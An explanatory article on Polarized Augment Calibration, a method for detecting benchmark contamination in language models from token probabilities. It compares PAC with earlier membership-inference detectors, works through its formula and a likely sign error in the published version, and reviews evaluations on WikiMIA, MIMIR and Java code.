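# Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC): a method for detecting benchmark contamination in language models

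## The problem PAC addresses and the detectors before it

Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC) is a method for judging, from the probabilities a language model gives to a text, whether that text was in the model's training data. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, introduced it. The six researchers, all at Zhejiang University in China, released the paper in May 2024, and Ye and colleagues published it that August in Findings of ACL 2024, a companion volume to the main yearly conference on computational linguistics. Their stated aim is to "help detect the contaminated data and diminish the contamination effect", where contaminated data means benchmark questions that have ended up in the training set. (The initials have nothing to do with "probably approximately correct" learning, an older piece of learning theory.)

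### Why leaked test items inflate a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. People use a model's score on it to estimate how well the model will do on similar questions that were not in its training data. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, undermines this estimate because the model can get some answers right by recall.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to those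 of uncontaminated models, so the gain came from memory of the exact text rather than skill at mathematics.

In that experiment, adding a single copy of the test set to the training data did not visibly raise scores. But in almost all the models, it pushed the loss on the test set (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) below the floor that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for unlimited training on clean data. That estimate relies on extrapolating a fitted curve a very long way. Still, contamination evidently changed the models' probabilities well before it changed their scores, which matters for detection.

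Much larger models also show signs of contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

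Contamination raised absolute scores across 47 publicly released models but rarely changed their ranking, according to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). It is therefore less of a problem for a reader choosing between models than for one who wants to know whether a model can really solve 80% of problems like those in the benchmark.

### Why searching the training data is rarely an option

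The obvious check, when the training data is available, is to search it for the test items, usually by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025). This matching can miss a paraphrased question, but it doesn't require a theory of how models memorise.

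It needs the training data, however, and developers of leading models keep theirs secret. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training set. Outsiders then have to trust that the developer kept the test items out, as *Gaperon* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of French and English models, points out. The alternative is to infer from how the finished model behaves whether it was trained on them.

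### Membership inference and how to score it

Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). An example is deciding whether a model was trained on a particular arithmetic question from a benchmark.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the task as a game. A coin toss decides whether an example is drawn from the training set (a member) or from the wider population that the training set came from (a non-member). The detector sees the example, can query the model, and must guess whether the example is a member. Its advantage is the true positive rate (the share of members it flags as members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags as members). A detector that flags 60 of 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members has an advantage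 of 0.4.

Nearly all the detectors below start from the token log-probability. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat on the", the log-probability of "mat" is about −0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is about −4.6. The log-probability is never above zero, and a value close to zero means the model gave the token a high probability.

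A detector turns these numbers into a score and classifies a text as a member if the score passes a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.7 means that the detector ranks the member higher in about 70 of 100 random pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

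### Three levels of access

An outsider's calculations depend on the access the developer provides. Someone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can run it and inspect its internal activity as well as its output. Someone with access to token probabilities can compute log-probabilities for any text, but nothing else. Someone who can see only the generated text can ask the model questions and read its replies.

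Cheng and colleagues call these settings white-box, grey-box and black-box, and count access to the training data itself as white-box too. Their survey covers the present range of methods reasonably well. The white-box methods it lists are n-gram search, similarity search that also catches paraphrases, and a classifier that uses the activations of a model's middle layers. The black-box methods include quizzes in which the model must pick the original wording of a test item from among reworded copies, and tests of whether it can fill in a masked part of a question. OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Verified also used generated text. One model prompted another for up to 15 turns to get it to reproduce what it had memorized of a task.

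Cheng and colleagues are right to classify PAC as grey-box, because it needs token probabilities, although Ye and colleagues call their setting "black-box". Ye and colleagues offer a way to reconstruct these probabilities when a commercial interface reveals only the few most likely tokens at each step. This lets PAC test more models, but the interface must still return some probabilities, so PAC cannot work with a chat window that returns only text. Researchers across the field use these labels inconsistently. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, also call access to token probabilities "black-box", while Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, call it "grey-box".

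### The loss attack and its fault

The oldest of the detectors that PAC builds on is the loss attack, which later researchers credit to Yeom and colleagues. (The word "attack" comes from privacy research, where the worry is that someone might learn whether your medical record was in a training set.) Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so an unusually low loss hints at membership. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is the average log-probability with its sign reversed:

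$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{member if } L(x) < \gamma$$

Here γ is the threshold. Many papers instead report perplexity, e^L(x), which ranks texts in the same order. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting, a gap between a model's performance on training data and on fresh data, is enough to make membership inference possible.

A text can have a low loss simply because it is easy to predict. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and sorted them by perplexity, hoping to find memorised text at the top. They found some, but also many false positives, mostly strings that were easy to predict because they repeated a phrase such as "I love you".

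The invented figures below show that the error can go in either direction. Suppose the first sentence was never in the training data and the second one was.

| Text | Member? | Loss under the model | Loss if the text had not been in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On Tuesday we went to the shop and bought some bread and milk." | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "The ferryman's ledger lists eleven quinces and a cracked astrolabe." | Yes | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

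A loss attack with a threshold of 2.5 gets both texts wrong. It flags the shopping trip, which is easy for any model of English to predict, and misses the ledger, which is still hard to predict even after training has made it easier. The last column separates the two correctly. Calibration tries to estimate that column by comparing the raw score with a reference score for how hard the text is anyway. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argued that the lack of calibration was a main reason existing detectors raised so many false alarms. In practice, nobody can observe the last column, so the next detectors try to guess it in different ways.

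### Correction by a second model or by compressed length

One guess comes from a reference model, a second model whose training data did not include the text or which has less capacity to memorise it:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x), \qquad \text{member if } S_{\text{ref}}(x) < \gamma$$

Carlini and colleagues used smaller versions of GPT-2 for this, and took the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference. They also tried something much cheaper. The compression program zlib shortens repetitive text a lot and varied text less, so the compressed length Z(x) is a crude measure of how much there is to predict:

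$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{member if } S_{\text{zlib}}(x) < \gamma$$

A page of "I love you" repeated and a memorised page of varied prose both have a low loss L(x), but only the varied prose has a large compressed length Z(x), so only its ratio stands out. Because L(x) is an average per token while Z(x) grows with the text, the ratio is a fair comparison only between texts of similar length. Every passage in the GPT-2 study had 256 tokens.

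Reference models work well only if their training data closely resemble the target's. Mattern and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on news summaries. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. The detector found 18.9% of members when its reference model was trained on other summaries from the same collection, but only 4.9% when the summaries came from other news categories. That is not much more than the 3.5% found by the plain loss attack. Such a closely matched reference model is rarely available for a large commercial model, because the mix of training data is secret and a model of comparable size would cost far too much to train.

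### The neighbourhood attack

Mattern and colleagues therefore dropped the second opinion and asked the same model about slightly different texts. Their neighbourhood attack makes n variants of the text, written $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$, and compares losses:

$$S_{\text{nbr}}(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_i), \qquad \text{member if } S_{\text{nbr}}(x) < \gamma$$

The main experiment used 100 variants, each with one word replaced. The replacements came from BERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks. BERT received a blurred version of the original word instead of a blank, because a blank in "The movie was ___" could be filled with "bad" as easily as "great". A sentence and its variants should be about equally likely in ordinary English, so if the model being tested predicts the original much more easily than all the variants, memorisation is the likely explanation.

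On the news summaries, this method found 8.3% of members at the same 1% false positive rate, better than every method except comparison with a reference model trained on data from the same collection. But the target was a small model fine-tuned on 60,000 summaries. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model is trained on far more text and typically sees each passage about once, which leaves much weaker evidence that a passage was included. Fu and colleagues also object that the original may score better than its variants only because the replacement words are rarer.

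Both kinds of comparison have some theoretical support. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an idealised model that fits its training data perfectly, the best possible test uses the probability the model gives a text divided by the text's true probability in human writing. That true probability is unknown, so one kind of comparison approximates it with a reference model and the other with altered copies of the text.

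### Min-K% Prob

Shi and colleagues took another route, with no reference score at all. Their hypothesis was that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that take the model by surprise, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Averaging over every token buries this signal under the many easy ones. Min-K% Prob keeps only the K% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities, a set of E tokens, and averages those:

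$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } K\%}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{member if } \text{Min-K\%}(x) > \epsilon$$

This time a score above the threshold ε suggests membership, because the formula keeps the sign of the log-probabilities. Shi and colleagues chose K = 20 after trying five values, so the score for a ten-token text is the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens. If their log-probabilities are −6 and −4, the score is −5.

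On Wikipedia pages about events before and after the models' training, Min-K% Prob reached an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the loss attack. It is also simple and takes little compute, which is probably why it became the detector that later methods try to outperform. But as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, it still tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. The sentence about bread and milk is an example of such text.

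All of these methods are now used mostly as baselines. Min-K%++, a successor to Min-K%, rescales each token's log-probability relative to those of the other tokens the model could have predicted at that position, so it needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary. New detectors still appear regularly, and the papers that introduce them, such as *Gap-K%* (2026) and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), compare their results with several of the older scores.

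PAC dates from the middle of this sequence and combines two of its ideas. Like Min-K% Prob, it scores only some of the tokens, but it uses the most expected tokens as well as the least expected ones. It takes the comparison with altered copies from calibration, and Ye and colleagues name the neighbourhood attack as perhaps the closest earlier work. Mattern and colleagues made the copies for that attack by carefully substituting synonyms. PAC uses a much cruder method, swapping random pairs of tokens, which needs no second model but usually breaks the grammar.

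## How PAC computes its score

PAC measures the gap between the model's best and worst predictions in a text, repeats the measurement on five scrambled copies, and takes the difference. Ye and colleagues expect scrambling to change the gap more for a text from the training data than for one that was not in it.

The number of copies was fixed at five to save computing time. The other settings were chosen by testing combinations on a small held-back sample of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These tests used LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta.

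### The polarized distance

The calculation starts from the log-probability of every token in the text. With an open model, a single pass of the text through the model gives them all. Where a commercial interface returns only the few most likely tokens, Ye and colleagues recover the others through an option to add a bias to the raw score of any token. They raise the bias γ on the token they want, u, until it just draws level with a token τ whose log-probability the interface does return. Then

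$$\log p(u) = \log p(\tau) - \gamma$$

If τ has a log-probability of −2 and u needs a bias of 5 to match it, the log-probability of u is −7. A binary search finds γ in perhaps ten queries. But each unlisted token needs its own search, so a 100-token text and its five copies could take about 6,000 queries.

PAC then sorts the log-probabilities and averages the highest k₁ = 5% of them and the lowest k₂ = 30%. These are groups of K₁ and K₂ tokens. The polarized distance is the gap between the two averages:

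$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K_1}\sum_{x_i \in \text{highest } k_1\%}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K_2}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k_2\%}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The distance is never negative, because the average of the highest values cannot be below the average of the lowest. It is small when the model predicts all the tokens in a text about equally well, and large when the text contains some tokens that the model gave very low probability.

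In practice, the lowest 30% largely determine the result. Almost any text contains a token that is close to certain, such as the second half of a familiar name, so the top average is usually just below zero. The result is therefore roughly the bottom average with its sign reversed, which is the negative of Min-K% Prob with K raised from 20 to 30.

### The scrambled copies

Ye and colleagues make each adjacent sample, or altered copy, by repeatedly swapping two randomly chosen tokens. The number of swaps is 0.3 times the number of tokens in the text. They took the random swap from Easy Data Augmentation, a set of simple text edits that Wei and Zou published in 2019 for training text classifiers.

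A 20-token text therefore undergoes six swaps. Take this sentence, and count each word as one token:

> The harbour clerk weighed nine crates of salted herring before noon and wrote the total down in faded green ink

Six swaps might turn it into this:

> The noon total weighed in crates faded salted clerk before harbour and wrote the herring down nine ink green of

Ten of the twenty words have not moved, which is about what one should expect. In a text of n tokens, a single swap misses a given token with probability 1 − 2/n, so the token escapes all 0.3n swaps with probability

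$$\left(1-\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.3n} \approx e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

A run of tokens is much less likely to stay in place than a single token. By the same reasoning, r neighbouring tokens all stay in place with a probability of about e^(−0.6r), which is 30% for a pair and 5% for a run of five. In the example, the longest surviving run is "and wrote the". Even a token that stays in place therefore usually follows an altered context.

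The actual share of altered text can be lower than 45%. In *The Poisoned Chalice*, a thesis on applying PAC to models of program code, Koohestani (2026) measured about 35% on Java files. Code often repeats brackets and semicolons, so many swaps probably exchange two identical tokens.

A swapped copy contains the same tokens as the original, so PAC avoids the objection that the neighbourhood attack introduces rarer words. But the copies are no longer plausible language. In *AST-PAC*, Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) point out that random swaps break the syntax of program code, which raises a code model's loss disproportionately. They built a variant of PAC that preserves syntax.

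### The score

PAC measures the polarized distance of each copy, averages the results, and compares this average with the distance of the original. In the form that gives members the higher score, the formula for N copies is

$$S_{\text{PAC}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\tilde{x}_i) - D(x), \qquad \text{member if } S_{\text{PAC}}(x) > \epsilon$$

where ε is the threshold. (Ye and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which appears to be a mistake; the reasons follow the example below.)

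With five copies, PAC needs six passes through the model. Takahashi and Ishihara (2025), whose software library *Fast-MIA* incorporates PAC's official code, timed PAC at 77 seconds on a set of short Wikipedia passages, compared with 12 seconds for either the loss attack or Min-K% Prob.

Averaging over several copies makes the score depend less on which random swaps were made. When Ye and colleagues varied the number of copies from one to ten, the AUC rose at first and then levelled off. Some random variation remains even with five copies. Takahashi and Ishihara ran PAC on the same passages under two software set-ups. The AUC was nearly the same (0.733 and 0.734), but the share of members that PAC caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 27.6% to 24.3%. The random swaps are the likely cause, because the loss attack and Min-K% Prob gave almost identical results under both set-ups.

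### A worked example

Suppose two sentences are each 20 tokens long. The one about the harbour clerk (text A) was in the training data, and the other (text B) was not. In each text, the top 5% of tokens is one token and the bottom 30% is six. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Most expected token | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Six least expected tokens | −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2 | −6.5, −6, −5.1, −4, −3.2, −2.2 |
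| Mean of the six | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Polarized distance | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Min-K% Prob (K = 20, four tokens) | −5.5 | −5.4 |
| Distances of the five copies | 8.0, 8.6, 7.9, 8.4, 8.1 | 6.1, 6.6, 5.8, 6.4, 6.1 |
| Mean distance of the copies | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| PAC score | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Min-K% Prob gives the two texts nearly the same score and ranks the non-member slightly ahead. The polarized distance alone does not distinguish them, but scrambling their words reveals a difference. In the first scrambled copy of text A, for example, the best-predicted token has a log-probability of −0.2 and the six worst-predicted tokens average −8.2, so the distance is 8.0. Text B was as hard to predict as text A before scrambling, but its predictability falls less when its words are moved. A threshold of 2.5 would classify both texts correctly.

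### The sign of the published formula

The PAC score is the original text's distance minus the mean distance of its scrambled copies. If the score is above the threshold, PAC classifies the text as a member of the training data. According to Ye and colleagues, a much greater distance for the original than for its scrambled copy is a sign of overfitting.

With the distance defined as top minus bottom, this runs backwards. Scrambling makes the badly predicted tokens even harder to predict, so it normally widens the gap. The published formula would give text A a score of −3.8 and text B a score of −1.8, and any threshold low enough to flag the member would flag the non-member too. A programmer who followed the paper to the letter would turn an AUC of 0.706 into 0.294. (The published average also has a smaller slip: its sum runs from 0 to N, which is one term too many.)

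The simplest explanation is that the definition of the distance subtracts its two terms in the wrong order. If it were bottom minus top, the distance would be negative, scrambling would make it more negative, and the published decision rule would work. The paper's results fit this reading. Without any copies, the distance reached an AUC of about 0.68 on a set of Wikipedia passages, nearly the same as Min-K% Prob. Since the distance is roughly Min-K% Prob with the sign reversed, it can reach that AUC only if small distances count as evidence of membership.

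Koohestani's thesis restates the published formula, but one of its charts shows mean PAC scores of around +7 on Java files. The published formula could produce such scores only if scrambling greatly reduced the distance, so the program behind the chart presumably subtracts in the opposite order. All this is inferred from formulas and results, but they make sense only if members score higher.

### The proof in the appendix

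Ye and colleagues describe PAC as "theory-supported" and offer a short proof that it separates members from non-members. The proof does not work. It starts from these bounds on the polarized distance of a text of n tokens, where E is the average log-probability of all its tokens:

$$0 \;\ge\; D(x) \;\ge\; \frac{K_1-K_2}{n}\,E$$

E is negative, and so is K₁ − K₂ with the default settings, because K₁ is smaller than K₂. The expression on the right is therefore positive. For a 20-token text with an average log-probability of −3, it equals (1 − 6)/20 × (−3) = 0.75, and no number can be both at most 0 and at least 0.75.

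Defining the distance as bottom minus top would make the left-hand bound hold but not the right-hand one, because a negative number cannot exceed 0.75. The right-hand bound also fails for the distance as published. If all 20 tokens have a log-probability of −3, for example, the top and bottom averages are equal and the distance is 0.

Even correct bounds would not show that PAC works. The proof derives a range for the final score, which is meant to shift as the model fits a text. But if members must score between 0 and 10 and non-members between 0 and 8, every text of both kinds could still score 5. Showing that PAC works also requires showing that the scores of members and non-members are distributed differently within their ranges. For that, the proof relies on the old premise of the loss attack, that training raises the probability of the training text.

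PAC relies on the reasonable idea that memory of an exact word order is fragile. If a model has memorised the sentence about the harbour clerk, it can easily predict "salted herring" after "nine crates of" because those words occurred together in training. Swapping two of those words removes that cue, leaving the model with only its general knowledge of English. Scrambling a sentence that was never in the training data removes no such cue, but it still damages the grammar and sense, so non-members also get positive scores. Memorised sentences should score higher because they also lose the cue.

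Some unseen texts are also predictable largely because of their word order. In the sentence about bread and milk, each phrase makes the next easier to predict, and scrambling the words would remove that predictability. Comparing a text with its scrambled copies corrects for how rare its words are, but much less well for how conventional their order is. PAC may therefore raise some of the same false alarms as the loss attack, and experiments are needed to measure how often.

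### Which part does the work

Ye and colleagues tested PAC's design on LLaMA-13B by removing or replacing one part of the method at a time. The test sets were WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages released with Min-K% Prob, and StackMIAsub, which they built from Stack Exchange posts. The full method reached an AUC of 0.706 on WikiMIA and 0.648 on StackMIAsub.

Without the copies, the AUC fell by 4.2% on WikiMIA and 5.4% on StackMIAsub. With the copies but only the bottom tokens, it fell by 2.1% and 0.7%. If these percentages are relative to the full method's AUC, in line with the relative gains the paper reports elsewhere, they can be converted back into AUCs and set beside the result for Min-K% Prob, which uses bottom tokens and no copies:

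| AUC on WikiMIA / StackMIAsub | No copies | Swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tokens only | 0.674 / 0.612 (Min-K% Prob) | 0.691 / 0.643 |
| Top and bottom tokens | 0.676 / 0.613 | 0.706 / 0.648 |

Most of PAC's improvement over Min-K% Prob clearly comes from the copies, although the comparison is slightly uneven because Min-K% Prob averages the lowest 20% of tokens here and PAC the lowest 30%. Adding only the copies to Min-K% Prob gives about half of PAC's improvement on WikiMIA and nearly all of it on StackMIAsub. Adding only the top tokens, the "polarized" part of the method, gains almost nothing, which is not surprising because the top 5% of a short text is a token or two with a log-probability near zero.

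Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. By a standard formula, the sampling error of a single AUC is about 0.013 on WikiMIA's 1,650 texts and 0.006 on StackMIAsub's 8,267. Comparing two scores on the same texts cancels part of this error. Even so, the 0.005 gain from the top tokens on StackMIAsub is too small to rely on, while the 0.035 gain from the copies is large enough.

However, the copies do not improve every score. When Ye and colleagues combined them with perplexity instead of the polarized distance, the AUC fell from 0.664 without copies to about 0.58 with them on WikiMIA, and from 0.605 to 0.50, or chance, on StackMIAsub. This may be because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. If scrambling raises the loss from 3 to 7, perplexity rises from 20 to about 1,100, so the difference between the two depends almost entirely on the copy's perplexity.

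The kind of edit matters as well. This table gives the fall in AUC from the full method when other edits replace the random swaps:

| Copies made by | WikiMIA | StackMIAsub |
|---|---|---|
| No copies at all | −4.2% | −5.4% |
| Random deletion | −7.2% | −6.3% |
| Synonym replacement | −8.0% | −6.9% |
| The neighbourhood attack's method | −7.5% | −12.7% |

Every alternative to swaps did worse than making no copies. Ye and colleagues think swaps work because they make a copy look more like a non-member. This is plausible because replacing a few words with synonyms leaves most of a memorised sequence intact. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of how much text it changes. Koohestani's syntax-preserving edits changed only about 5% of the simplest Java files and did worse on them than ordinary swaps, so the amount may matter.

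These ablations cover only one model. Ye and colleagues chose their settings on that same model, using posts from the same source as StackMIAsub, which may slightly inflate the full method's results. A bigger concern is that both test sets take their members from before 2017 and their non-members from 2023 or later, so a detector can benefit from changes in topic and wording. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members for wording and, where possible, for date. In that test, PAC averaged an AUC of 0.66, the same as Min-K% Prob, which makes no copies.

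## How well PAC tells seen text from unseen text

Ye and colleagues compared PAC with six older detectors on ten language models, and PAC had the highest AUC in every comparison. The older detectors were the loss attack, zlib, the reference model, the neighbourhood attack, Min-K% Prob, and a method that compares a text's perplexity with that of its lower-case version. Eight of the models were open and had 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The other two were davinci-002 and babbage-002, base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

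The texts came from the same two collections as the ablations, WikiMIA (1,650 passages) and StackMIAsub (8,267 posts). The passages are from Wikipedia pages about events. The posts, a subset of a larger collection called StackMIA, are from the 20 largest Stack Exchange sites and contain no formulas or code. Both test sets are close to half members and half non-members. Each suited eight of the ten models, and this table gives the average AUC over those eight:

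| Detector | WikiMIA | StackMIAsub |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | 0.657 | 0.621 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.629 | 0.593 |
| Loss attack | 0.613 | 0.587 |
| zlib | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| Neighbourhood attack | 0.590 | 0.554 |
| Reference model | 0.581 | 0.520 |
| Lower case | 0.537 | 0.519 |

Ye and colleagues report relative gains in AUC over the best rival of 4.5% on WikiMIA and 5.9% on StackMIAsub. On WikiMIA, PAC scores 0.657 and the rival 0.629. This difference of 0.028 means that, given one seen and one unseen text, PAC ranks them correctly about three more times in every hundred. The lead on StackMIAsub is also 0.028, or 4.7%. The 5.9% figure is the gain on one model, LLaMA-13B, and seems to have been put in the row of averages by mistake.

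The lead also varies a lot between models. On StackMIAsub, more than a third of it comes from StableLM-7B, where PAC scored 0.589 and Min-K% Prob 0.510. Without that model, the average lead shrinks to 0.021. On WikiMIA with LLaMA2-13B, PAC scored 0.560, barely above zlib's 0.555.

Ye and colleagues did not test some of the rival methods at their strongest. Their reference models were mostly smaller models from the same family as the target, such as Pythia-70M for Pythia-6.9B. Models in the same family are usually trained on the same texts, so subtracting the smaller model's loss removes part of the signal. For the neighbourhood attack, they made 25 heavily edited copies of each text, whereas Mattern and colleagues had made 100 copies with one changed word each. Min-K% Prob is the most important comparison because it came second on average and needs little setup.

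PAC still scored highest when Ye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 lightly reword the texts, with average AUCs of 0.659 on WikiMIA and 0.577 on StackMIAsub. They also tested it on fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a trained model to particular tasks. After they trained LLaMA-13B for five passes over Platypus, a set of questions and answers, PAC did well even compared with perplexity, which such training directly lowers.

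### Old members and new non-members

Both collections use dates to guess what a model has seen. The members date from before 2017 and come from sites that developers commonly use for training. The non-members date from 2023 or later, after developers had gathered the data for most of these models, so it is fairly safe to treat them as unseen. But the date gap also creates a distribution shift, a difference in wording, topic or date that makes it possible to tell members from non-members without using the model.

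On WikiMIA the shift is large. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) first tried a rule that needs no language model. It labels a passage a member if the latest date in it falls before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this rule caught 52.3% of members. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest, where it caught 94.7%. The best published result from a detector that does use the language model was 43.2%, for Min-K%++, the successor to Min-K% Prob.

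The Stack Exchange posts have a milder version of the same fault. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a similar word-count classifier on several collections. Its AUC was 0.988 to 0.994 on WikiMIA and 0.612 on StackMIAsub, where the words it relied on included "magnetic", "people" and "surface". PAC averaged 0.621 on StackMIAsub and scored below 0.612 on three of the eight models. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled posts, while PAC needed only a small labelled sample to choose its settings. Still, an AUC of about 0.62 on these posts is not by itself evidence of memorisation. The true shift may be larger, since a better classifier might find differences that word counts miss.

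Both detectors scored the same texts, so the shift alone doesn't explain PAC's lead over Min-K% Prob, but detectors can differ in how strongly they respond to it. For example, an older model finds a post about a product that went on sale in 2023 hard to predict even in the right order. Scrambling the post therefore reduces its predictability less, and PAC gives it a low score for reasons unrelated to memorisation. PAC's lead could come from detecting memorised text better or from being more sensitive to new topics, and the results on the two collections don't show which. Meeus and colleagues conclude that comparisons between detectors on such data are unreliable.

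PAC's performance also varies by model. On the same WikiMIA passages, its AUC was 0.706 for LLaMA-13B and 0.560 for its successor, LLaMA2-13B. Ye and colleagues don't explain the drop. It might be partly due to more recent training data, which would make text about recent events easier for the model to predict.

### Members and non-members from one source

A fairer test draws both groups at random from the same pool. This is possible for the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on the Pile, a large open collection of text with a randomly chosen part held back. MIMIR, a test set that Duan and colleagues released in 2024, takes its members from the training part and its non-members from the held-back part. Web text repeats itself so much that many held-back passages also occur largely in the training part, so Duan and colleagues removed those with the most overlap. The version that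 Meeus and colleagues used excludes non-members with more than 80% of their 13-word runs in the training data. On the six kinds of text in that version, using word counts alone to tell members from non-members scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to guessing.

Meeus and colleagues ran PAC on MIMIR together with the older detectors and Min-K%++. Like its predecessor, Min-K%++ averages the lowest K% of token scores, but it first standardises each log-probability:

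$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μᵢ is the average log-probability of all the tokens that could have come at position i, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. Suppose a token has a log-probability of −4 and σᵢ is 1. If μᵢ is −1, the model put most of its probability on a few tokens, and this token scores −3. The same token scores +1 if μᵢ is −5, because the model then spread its probability over many tokens and a log-probability of −4 is above average.

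These are the AUCs for a version of Pythia-6.9B whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data:

| Detector | Wikipedia | Range over six kinds of text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (LLaMA-2) | 0.529 | 0.503–0.537 | 0.524 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.515 | 0.492–0.530 | 0.516 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.510 | 0.491–0.529 | 0.512 |
| Loss attack | 0.515 | 0.484–0.525 | 0.510 |
| PAC | 0.482 | 0.476–0.505 | 0.484 |

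Each AUC for a single kind of text has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so none of these detectors does much better than chance and their ranking means little. PAC scored 0.697 on WikiMIA with the ordinary Pythia-6.9B, but only 0.482 on MIMIR's Wikipedia passages with a nearly identical model. Removing duplicates from the training data probably weakened that model's memory somewhat, and some overlap between members and non-members remains, but most of the drop is most likely due to MIMIR lacking the shift between members and non-members found in WikiMIA.

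The reversed sign in PAC's published formula probably does not explain the AUCs below 0.5, because PAC scored above 0.5 in another experiment by Meeus and colleagues. That experiment used "copyright traps", made-up passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers generated the non-members in the same way but left them out of the training data. PAC's AUC was 0.512 for traps that appeared 10 times in the training data, 0.545 for 100 times and 0.587 for 1,000 times. For traps that appeared 1,000 times, the loss attack reached 0.592, Min-K% Prob 0.626 and a comparison with LLaMA-2 as the reference model 0.704.

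PAC detects memorisation when there is enough of it, but on the traps it did no better than the plain loss attack. The traps are odd texts that are harder to predict than normal prose, so results on benchmark questions might differ. PAC's AUC was much higher on OLMo-Detect, which suggests that detection is possible on some matched sets, though PAC only tied with Min-K% Prob there. PAC's clear lead over Min-K% Prob on prose comes from the collections where the members are old texts and the non-members are new ones.

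### Program code: ahead of the loss attack

Program code gives PAC a second chance, because some code models have public training data. Koohestani, in the bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ran PAC and the loss attack on about 12,500 Java files from The Heap, a collection of code for testing models. The members included near-duplicates of training files as well as exact copies. PAC did better on both code models and about equally well on SmolLM3, a general-purpose model:

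| Model | Loss attack | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.625 | 0.662 |
| Mellum-4B | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.573 | 0.578 |

PAC detected near-duplicates almost as well as exact copies on StarCoder2 (0.661 and 0.662), but the gap was larger on Mellum (0.679 and 0.712). Koohestani takes this as a sign that small edits do not hide a file's origin. Koohestani also suggests that some of the matches may be short files that resemble each other because programmers reuse the same boilerplate and licence notices.

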